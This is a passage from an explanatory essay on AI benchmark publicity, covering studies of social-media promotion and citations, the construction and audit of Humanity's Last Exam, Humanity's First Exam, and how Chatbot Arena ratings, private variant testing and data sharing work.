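| Life sciences | 550 | One post by a scientist, with 15,257 followers on average at the start | 7% to 12% more after three years, not significant |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | One post by an account with a few thousand followers | 12.8 v. 16.5 after four and a half years, not significant |

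Two of the three trials that reported gains are in dispute. The surgery trial reported by far the largest effect, but Davis (2020), in *Reanalysis of Tweeting Study Yields No Citation Benefit*, went through the same papers again and found no effect. The researchers who ran the trial stand by their result. In the cardiology trial, readers could open the promoted articles free for 24 hours, which may itself have increased citations. The analysis also assumed that citation counts vary less than they do. Under a more realistic assumption, the p-value is 0.17, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. The headache trial promoted only 24 papers, and its gain was significant in two of three databases.

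The trial by Branch and colleagues is closest to what a researcher would normally do. Eleven life scientists with popular accounts each chose a journal. Every month, a coordinator drew five of its new papers at random, and the scientist posted about one but not the other four. After ten rounds, there were 110 promoted papers and 440 controls. An average post had 2,973 views and 18 clicks through to the paper. In the five journals with download figures, people downloaded the promoted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the post, but the difference mostly faded within days.

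Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 330 promoted papers to confirm a true gain of 12%, and 770 to confirm one of 7%. Their trial therefore doesn't rule out a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely. A rough calculation from their p-value suggests that the result would be hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about a third, which is well below the 58% estimate for computer science.

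Schmidt and colleagues provide stronger evidence against even a modest gain. Their promoted articles received fewer citations than the controls, probably by chance. In their second analysis, the 95% range runs from 43% fewer citations to 5% more. However, the study covered a single neurosurgery journal, and each promoted article had only one post.

### Who sees the post

Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024) reports the objection that the accounts in the early trials had few followers. This is a fair criticism of the public health trial, but less so of the life sciences trial, where some of the accounts had more than 40,000 followers by the end. But Branch and colleagues note that about half the followers of accounts this size are members of the public, who rarely write papers and so rarely cite any.

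Weissburg and colleagues say that AK and Komatsuzaki have much larger audiences than the accounts in earlier studies, and that AI researchers are much more active on X than people in other fields. Results from a neurosurgery journal's account may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a post by AK. The obvious test would be for AK to spend a year choosing at random which papers to post from among similar ones.

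Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether reach matters. Peoples, Midway and colleagues (2016), in *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research*, examined 1,599 papers and found that those with more posts had more citations, but that the number of followers who could have seen the posts made no significant difference. If exposure caused the citations, a larger audience should have increased them. The results fit better with the view that good papers attract both posts and citations.

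In physics, visibility does seem to increase citations. The preprint site arXiv announces new papers every day in a list ordered by time of submission. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list had a median number of citations 83% higher than papers further down. Much of this was due to authors who timed their submissions to get the top position, and who may have done so for their best work. But papers that reached the top by accident still had a 44% advantage, and in two areas of particle physics the accidental advantage was 38% and 71%. Nearly everyone who reads the list is a specialist who might cite the paper, which probably explains why position had a clearer effect than posts to a general audience.

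Publicity can also help researchers in ways that citations don't measure. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 519 economists who were looking for jobs. The researchers posted each candidate's main paper from a single account, then asked established economists to repost a random selection with a comment. The reposts increased views by 441%. Candidates selected for reposting were invited to about one more campus visit than the others, who averaged 5.4, but the 95% range runs from almost no gain to two extra visits. They also received slightly more job offers, though that difference could be due to chance.

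A reposter's academic standing seemed to matter more than their follower count. Job candidates whose papers were assigned to highly cited economists to repost gained more campus visits than those assigned to less cited ones, while enthusiastic wording made little difference. For benchmark makers, this suggests that a short post from a respected researcher may help more than thousands of extra views.

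### Short titles and memorable names

Most of the available research on titles is about their length. *The advantage of short paper titles* (Letchford, Moat and Preis, 2015) found that journals whose papers have shorter titles receive more citations per paper. The study covered 140,000 articles, according to *Do declarative titles affect readers’ perceptions of research findings?* Letchford and colleagues suggest that papers with short titles may be easier to understand. But journals differ in many other ways, and some prestigious ones may insist on short titles.

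Other studies disagree about title length. The guide *Title, abstract and keywords* cites three in which shorter titles did better, two in which longer ones did, and five that found no relationship. The effects found were weak or moderate. Content may also matter, as *Every scientist is a memory researcher* cites studies in which titles that state the main result had higher citation rates.

None of this tests whether an acronym or a joke helps. Both are common in research on language models and their predecessors. *Transformers Go for the LOLs* (2022), a paper on generating funny titles automatically, gives the example of a long title with a hard-to-pronounce acronym, which begins "Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset".

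Most people see a paper's title once or twice, but they repeat a benchmark's name whenever they report or argue about a score. A short, distinctive name is easier to remember and search for, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit. The studies of title length can't show how large that benefit is.

### The parts of a launch post

A typical launch post has a name, a single chart, a surprisingly low score and a list of well-known models. For example, a team that has tested whether AI models can read bus timetables might introduce "TimetableBench", announce that the best model answers only 23% of the questions correctly, and attach a bar chart of the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reader can understand the post in a few seconds without learning who wrote the answer key or whether anyone checked it.

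The trials come closer to testing the chart than any other part. Branch and colleagues told their scientists to include a figure or other image in every post, and 96% of the posts in the neurosurgery trial had a figure. Neither trial found a significant gain in citations. But the control papers had no posts, so the trials can't show whether a post with a chart leads to more citations than one without.

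A low benchmark score may help a post spread because the score surprises people. The Scientist's *Tweet Talk* quotes Stefanie Haustein, a researcher at the University of Montreal, who found that the most popular scientific articles on Twitter stressed health or had "a humorous or surprising component". She found no link between posts and citations. Her research is older and covered other subjects, but it suggests that surprise may attract readers who will never use the benchmark. That attention may still be enough for a data vendor or a start-up, since neither depends on citations.

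The evidence on names is even weaker, because it concerns the length of titles. Some benchmark names, such as "Humanity's Last Exam", also make a claim about the test, and counting words cannot show the effect of that claim.

Listing famous models gives the companies that made them, and their fans, a reason to react, though none of these studies tests this. If AI resembles the economics job market, the most valuable reaction would be a repost by a respected researcher at one of those companies. Wei's advice to run a benchmark on other people's models relies on the same idea.

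All four parts take little effort. Writing a post and drawing a chart takes perhaps an hour, far less than validating the benchmark. Even if the expected gain is only one or two citations, a benchmark maker has good reason to write the post. The better-supported estimates are closer to that than to 44 citations, but makers who have seen a few launches go viral may well expect more.

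## Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions with an ambitious name. The Center for AI Safety made it with Scale AI, a data vendor, and released it in January 2025. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. An outside group later found that many of the answers in two subjects were probably wrong, but companies kept quoting scores on the exam.

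### The call for questions

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had earlier created MMLU. Fortune (2025) reports that he traces Humanity's Last Exam to a conversation with Elon Musk, who dismissed MMLU's questions as "undergrad level" and wanted ones fit for a world-class expert. Hendrycks also advised Musk's AI company, xAI.

The organisers asked the public for questions on 16 September 2024. Reuters' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) notes that this was days after OpenAI previewed its o1 model, which Hendrycks said had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) offered a share of a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship of the resulting paper. The best 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each. The Center for AI Safety's page of the same title added that people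 with more accepted questions would be listed higher among the authors.

Co-authorship was probably the bigger attraction for many academics, since one accepted question was enough to earn it. It also helped publicize the test, because nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, and their universities had a reason to write about it. Texas A&M (2026), for example, ran a feature quoting its own contributor, Tung Nguyen.

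### The name and the release

Baack and colleagues mention that the organisers originally planned to call the test "Humanity's Last Stand". According to the online encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* on systems-analysis.ru, they chose the new name because it was less apocalyptic and suited the format better. The new name was still bold, and the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) described the test as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Closed-ended questions have a definite answer that a program can check.

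The Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* admits that the name "might seem melodramatic" but defends it by citing the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the exam will very likely be the last test of general knowledge that humans write and score. He may be right about the writing, but the exam's makers already used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to grade the answers.

Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at the release. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the final set correctly and o1 answered 8.0%. Hendrycks said of the new test, "We will see how long that lasts," and recalled that the best score on MATH, another of his benchmarks, had gone from under 10% to over 90% in three years.

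Some of the coverage was less careful. The newsletter FutureParty repeated the exam's abandoned name with a "Lol" and described all the questions as multiple-choice, although only 24% of the final set are. A year later, the headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* suggested that a high score "might point to the first signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities). The article reports that the exam's makers reject this reading.

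*Nature* published the work in January 2026 under a much plainer title, after the original name had already drawn publicity. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, gives the full name in the abstract and introduction, then uses only the initials HLE. The abstract calls the test "an expert-level" benchmark instead of the "final" one. Scientific journals tend to prefer descriptive titles, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the makers regretted the name.

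### How a question got in

Contributors had to submit a question, its answer and a written explanation. Before anyone else saw the question, the website tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no image, the website also tested it on two smaller or earlier versions of o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

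Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts at writing questions, of which about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final ones.

The low scores were therefore partly a result of how the questions were chosen, as the makers acknowledge. The first chart in the *Nature* version shows the four models used to screen the questions doing well on older benchmarks and very badly on this one. GPT-4o was tested on questions it had already failed, so it could hardly have scored well. It got a few right only because models don't give the same answer every time. The makers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

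Scores from models that were not used to screen the questions are better evidence of the exam's difficulty. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released months after the exam, scored 7.8%. The exam was clearly hard for other models of that generation too.

The same caution applies to a second headline result, that models were wildly overconfident, which was based on the confidence ratings they gave with their answers. A model that is right 70% of the time when it gives a rating of 70% is well calibrated, but it will look badly overconfident if it is judged only on questions it got wrong. The four models used to screen questions had calibration errors, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, of 83% to 89%. The errors were 72% to 75% for DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not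 used for screening. So the overconfidence was real, but the selection rule probably exaggerated it for the screening models.

### How the rule concentrates errors

Humanity's Last Exam admitted a question only if several good models all disagreed with its answer key. Such disagreement can mean that the question is very hard or that the key is wrong, and the selection rule does not distinguish between the two. In most other settings, unanimous disagreement would be a reason to recheck the key.

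An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong keys. The models fail 20% of the 900 sound questions, so 180 of those go forward. They fail 95% of the flawed ones, because a model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the key, so 95 of those go forward too. The flawed share of the survivors is

95 / (95 + 180) = 34.5%

Of the submitted questions, 10% were flawed, compared with about 35% of those that survived. This can happen without anyone cheating or being unusually careless.

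The effect is weaker when the sound questions are harder. If the models failed 80% of the sound questions instead of 20%, 720 of them would go forward, and the flawed share would be 12%. In the real project, about 19% of attempts passed. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and nearly all of those passed, about a quarter of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers would have been flawed. This estimate is rough because many attempts were probably revised versions of the same question.

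Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but the instructions in the preprint did not require them to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes. The limit was understandable with 13,000 specialised questions to review. But an expert will often need more than five minutes to check a question that defeats the best AI models and takes graduate training to answer.

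Humanity's Last Exam offered contributors up to $5,000 and co-authorship of the paper, which gave them a reason to keep changing a question until the models failed. They could do this by making the question deeper, or by making it more obscure or ambiguous.

After the release, the organisers paid people to report mistakes and removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but not without one, then checked these by hand. This check could only remove questions on which the model agreed with the answer key, so it would usually leave in questions with a wrong key. The reporting period ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers published the final 2,500 questions on 3 April.

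### FutureHouse's audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes how FutureHouse used AI analysis and human expert review to compare the answers and explanations with published research. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers.

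One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, that some chemists doubt it would behave as a noble gas, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It also considered the question trivia with little relevance to research. It believed the reward for stumping models had produced many trick questions like this one.

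The conflicts the audit found with the literature are strong evidence against the exam's answers but don't prove them wrong, because published papers can be mistaken or out of date. FutureHouse also had something to gain from showing that its own kind of tool could find errors in a famous test. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of the exam, so the 29% figure can't be applied to the mathematics questions, which account for 41%.

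### The makers' reply

The makers responded by having several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and report a disagreement rate of about 18%. If one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question, the rate would be 25%, just below the lower end of FutureHouse's range. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many experts it should take to reject a question.

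"Humanity's Last Exam" gives a good argument for using several reviewers. In some cases, only one expert knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter, and a lone reviewer who didn't know of it would have rejected a sound question.

Their other two arguments are weaker. They say that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can seldom confirm in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Both points may be true, but they state in the abstract of the same paper that every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An answer based on one person's unpublished experiments isn't easy to verify.

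The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, or about 385 questions. They paid students from leading American universities to solve a sample in full, removed or revised the kinds of questions that caused problems, and then repeated the process on a new sample. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* version and 300 according to the preprint. With 200 questions, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

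They describe this level as in line with other well-known benchmarks, including Natural Questions, which Wei stopped using because of its faulty answer key.

### Corrected versions

There are now several versions of the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller set called "Bio/Chem Gold", which keeps only the chemistry and biology questions that passed its checks. Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, has also produced a checked version. This work is useful, though a company that competes on a test is not the ideal one to correct it.

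The exam's makers started HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections and new questions. They intend researchers to switch to it once models approach the highest score that the original's errors allow. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists the original exam under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and includes a version called "HLE-Diamond" in its current index.

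Correcting a benchmark makes its scores more accurate but no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. A model that scores 50% on a cleaned set isn't necessarily better than one that scored 45% on the original. A score labeled only "HLE" therefore no longer shows which version of the test was used.

### Adoption after the audit

Model builders continued to cite Humanity's Last Exam after FutureHouse published its audit. Baack and colleagues counted the benchmarks in 2025 release announcements and found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions came after the audit. It was the ninth most popular benchmark of the year, and the sixth among closed models, whose builders do not release the underlying files.

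Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality seems to have little effect on its popularity. They are probably right, but their figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The exam was new in January, and a successful new benchmark would normally gain users through the year. If companies had mentioned it at a steady rate, about 45% of the mentions would have come after July. The actual share was higher, so use kept growing, but nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the audit.

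Companies also had a legitimate reason to keep reporting their scores, because once rivals have published theirs, people may suspect that a company that leaves the test out did badly on it. The audit found problems in fewer than a fifth of the questions' subject areas, and a wrong answer in the key usually takes a point from every model. But a company could have kept the comparison and given the error rate in a footnote.

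### Scores in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models answered about half of the questions correctly. Scale AI's table of 1 May, which Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 46.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro second with 44.3%. Developers' own figures were higher. The page *Humanity's Last Exam* on There's AI For That, which collects these figures, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0%. Stronger models have come out since, so these are probably no longer the highest scores.

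Three models appear in both lists:

| Model | Scale AI's table | Builder's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 46.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 ranks last of the three in Scale AI's table but first by the developers' own figures. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different settings, such as how long a model could think or whether it could use tools. Tools can raise scores a lot, even on questions chosen to resist a web search. The newsletter 42neurons reported in 2025 that training had raised the score of a Moonshot AI research agent, which searches the web and runs code, from 8.6% to 26.9%. Developers have also had access to the public questions since the release, so some models may have been trained on them.

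Wrong answer keys account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose that 15.4% of the keys are wrong and that models always miss those questions. Wrong keys would then explain about one in six failures for GPT-4o, which missed 97% of the exam, and more than one in four for a model that scores 46%. A model that answered every other question correctly would score about 85%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had learned the key's wrong answers.

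### Meta's interest in the test

Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, supervised the exam with Hendrycks and Scale AI's Summer Yue. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired Wang as its head of AI. In April 2026 Meta reported that its model Muse Spark scored 42.8% on the exam. The complaint is that Meta was advertising its model with a test co-authored by its own AI chief.

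There is little sign that the conflict of interest affected the result. Hundreds of outside experts wrote the questions, and the exam was public before Wang joined Meta. In its table, Scale AI scored Muse Spark about two points lower than Meta did and ranked it behind models from Google and OpenAI.

The private questions are a better reason for concern. The exam's makers use them to check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones, so the check depends on trusting the people who run it. Meta now owns almost half of Scale AI, which ranks Meta's models, and this is the kind of conflict of interest that Truong and colleagues worry about. Nothing in the published scores suggests that Meta has seen the private questions.

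Disclosure would have been an easy remedy, but the *Nature* version declares no competing interests. It lists Wang under Scale AI, although Meta had hired him before the journal accepted the paper in November 2025. The declaration also omits Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI, another company that quotes its scores on the exam.

### The case for the exam

Humanity's Last Exam got its questions from an unusually wide range of experts. Contributors came from 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. MMLU, by contrast, took its questions from free websites. Two University of Sydney authors also stressed the breadth of fields involved (University of Sydney, 2026). However, mathematics dominates the final set, and the humanities and social sciences together supply only 9% of the questions.

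The exam also lasted reasonably well. More than a year after its release, the leading models' scores on it still varied widely, whereas models saturated GLUE within a year. Errors in the answer key don't explain that variation, since they lower every model's score.

"Humanity's Last Exam" is more open about its limits than most benchmark papers. It estimates its own error rate, describes a weakness in its review process, and states that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". Its makers also paid for reports of mistakes. People who saw only the name and the chart would not have learned any of this.

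Nguyen told Texas A&M that Humanity's Last Exam is one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence. It gives people a vivid idea of what models can and can't do, but a single human expert would fail most of it too, because hardly anyone knows both hummingbird anatomy and Palmyrene. A model that scores 46% does far better than any one expert would, though well below what all the experts could score together.

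### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark whose name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. It has 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the benchmark and a public contest to find more such tasks. The contest runs for three weeks and has $50,000 in prizes, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

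*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures whether models get easy things right every time. It groups prompts into families of four similar prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. Most benchmarks don't show this consistency, which is useful to know about when someone plans to rely on a model.

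Easy questions also avoid the older exam's main weakness, errors in the answer key. Almost anyone can check how many mugs are steaming, and if the best models agree with 98% of the key, few of its answers can be wrong.

The makers chose their starting prompts by three criteria, which they call Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value. Shock Value means that people should be surprised when a leading model fails. This criterion is a reasonable way to find gaps in a model's abilities, and it works equally well for finding examples that people will share.

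## Chatbot Arena, a ranking by users' votes

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks AI models by users' votes rather than against an answer key. Visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, which the site publishes as a leaderboard. Arena has no fixed set of tasks, so it isn't strictly a benchmark, but model builders quote their rank on it as they would a benchmark score. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Cohere, a company whose models appear on the site, reported that a few large builders had privately tested many versions of their models there and could choose to publish only the best result.

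### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models picked by the site, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A or B, calling it a tie, or marking both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents a model's reputation from swaying the vote. Because visitors keep writing new prompts, builders have no complete list of questions to memorise.

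Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

A program looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes. The site then rescales them into ratings, which work like chess ratings in that only the gap between two models matters. For a gap of D points, the formula becomes

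P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Leaving ties aside, a model rated 50 points above another should win only about 57% of the votes between them, because 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.57. With a 100-point lead, it should win 64%.

The ratings are also uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a rating based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points. After 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points, so the 95% range extends about 12 points either way. The site accounts for these ranges when it ranks models.

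### From a Berkeley project to a $3.1 billion company

LMSYS, a research group with members from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the method, lists sponsors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Google and Microsoft, which both had a direct interest in how AI models rank.

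According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the project became a company in April 2025. Berkeley researchers Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang founded it with Ion Stoica, a professor there. The company, then called LMArena, announced $100 million in funding the next month and promised to remain a "neutral, open, community-driven space". It raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, which Reuters reported was triple the figure from about eight months earlier. AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* explains that the company shortened its name to Arena in 2026 as it expanded beyond language models.

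*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. That brought its total funding to about $450 million. Along with the funding news, Arena released an "Alignment Index", intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

Arena makes money by selling model builders and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors. It began selling these in September 2025. Its annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year) rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay according to use, so this income could fall quickly if they buy less. Angelopoulos says that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as data vendors such as Mercor and Scale AI.

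Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks some of its own customers. There is no evidence that paying customers get better ratings, and selling ratings would be very risky for a company whose business depends on people trusting them. Subtler favours, such as testing rules that suit the largest customers, are harder to rule out. Outsiders can check only a little of the data. In January 2026, LMArena reported that visitors had cast 50 million votes since May and that it had released 145,000 comparisons, a number equal to about 0.3% of the votes.

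### Why builders want a high rank

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web. Journalists also find the leaderboard convenient, since readers need no technical knowledge to understand that a model came first. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* recommends it to anyone who wants to know "who's up and who's down" in AI.

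*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) says that people now use these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. That is plausible, though it is hard to say how much money a given rank brings in. *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) calls the site's tests the "de facto standard" and says leading builders go there to find out whether their latest model works. Midha was explaining why Andreessen Horowitz had invested in the company, so he had reason to stress its importance.

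First place can change hands within days. A Google model took it on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Google model on 21 November. On 4 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top. Each change gives a company something to announce. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to take first place twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once. They are probably right, since developing a leading model from scratch takes longer than that.

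### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. But the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta described in small print as optimised for conversation. The version that people could download was different. Users soon noticed that the one on Chatbot Arena wrote much longer answers and used a lot of emojis.

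LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could judge, and said it would update its policies. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd.

Visitors may really have preferred the experimental version, so their votes were not necessarily wrong. Meta's announcement was misleading because it used that version's rating to promote another model. Singh and colleagues mention the episode as an example of the wider problem that nothing guaranteed a model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

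### What voters reward besides correctness

The site's operators had already measured the effect of style in August 2024 by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and formatting between the two answers. They estimated these effects together with the models' strengths. Length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold type. After they corrected for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

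This method can't fully separate style from substance. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough, or because it contains a step the other answer left out. Correcting for length removes some credit in both cases. Comparing the two versions of Maverick also suggests that style affects votes, but doesn't prove it, since Meta may have changed more than the style.

Voters also cannot always tell which answer is correct. Someone who asks about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer will probably choose the clearer or more confident reply unless they look it up. However, AI Engineer notes that the founders' 2024 paper found good agreement between visitors' votes and experts' ratings. For many ordinary requests, such as rewriting an email, the user's preference is much of what a builder wants to know.

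The visitors are not typical of all users. Singh and colleagues think many of the visitors are software developers, which would explain the many puzzles and mathematics problems. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian could rise in the ranking without improving.

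Some voters may be dishonest. Singh and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that people could easily work out which model had written an answer and then vote for their favourite. The site limits votes from each internet address, uses tests to block bots and discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its name.

### 27 private variants from Meta

Builders can test an unreleased model on the site under a code name. The site removes these private tests from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues wrote a program to find out how often they happened. From January to March 2025, the program collected 5,864 comparisons on the site and asked the models "Who are you?" To avoid distorting the ratings, the researchers kept the volume low and voted only for ties.

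"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 64 private models and attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's total rose to 43 when a separate leaderboard for questions about images was included. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories, and it did not identify the makers of another 14 models.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Some of LMArena's experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT because they passed questions on to other companies' models. Another company's model could also name Meta if it was built on Llama, which Meta lets people download. But most of the 27 gave consistent answers dozens of times, and LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply. The study took place while Meta was preparing Llama 4, so Meta's total may have been unusually high that quarter. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the NeurIPS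 conference later that year, its abstract attributed the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the 27 variants scored, so the study could not measure how much Meta gained. Singh and colleagues tried a small version of the experiment themselves by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

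### How much luck the best of 27 adds

Suppose a builder submits N identical copies of a model under different code names. All have the same true rating, but each gets different voters and opponents, so the measured ratings scatter around the true one. The highest measured rating is below a value x only if all N are. If each copy's rating has probability F(x) of being below x, the highest has probability F(x)^N.

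With 10 copies, the median of the highest rating is the point where F(x)^10 = 0.5, or F(x) = 0.933. On a bell curve, that point is 1.5 standard errors above the true rating. The table gives the average excess, which is close to the median, for several values of N. The last column assumes 3,000 votes for each copy.

| Copies tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In rating points |
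|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

Luck alone would thus give a builder with 27 identical copies about 13 extra points. Under the win-probability formula, that is equivalent to winning 52% of votes against an equal opponent instead of 50%. The difference is tiny for users, but it can raise a model several places where ratings are close.

The advantage shrinks as the winning copy collects new votes, because those votes did not affect its selection. If the site pools old and new votes, the advantage halves once the copy has received as many votes after selection as before.

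Real variants differ in quality. One of the paper's illustrations assumes that their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the measurement error of 6.3 points gives a total spread of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 variants would be about 42 points above the average. In proportion to the two variances, about 38 of those points would come from the chosen variant being better at winning votes, and about 4 from luck.

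The strongest complaint about private testing is that a builder with 27 attempts can search for whatever Arena's visitors like, while a rival with one attempt has to guess. This is a more serious objection than that lucky models get inflated ratings. The search improves the product if visitors like what is useful, but if they like length and flattery, it makes a model more popular on the site without making it more useful, as Goodhart's law would predict.

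### Who gets the data

Builders also get data from the comparisons. A builder that runs its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to it, and can study these prompts or train on them. Builders whose models run on another company's servers may have to request the data from the site, which shares 20% of the comparisons involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Entering private variants increases a builder's share. In Cohere's experiment, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

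The site also shows some models more often than others. On their busiest days, one model from Google and one from OpenAI each took part in 34% of the comparisons the researchers collected, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3% on any day. These peaks come from samples of 100 to 152 comparisons a day, and picking the busiest day overstates a model's usual share, just as picking the best of 27 ratings overstates its quality, but a tenfold difference is far too large to be chance.

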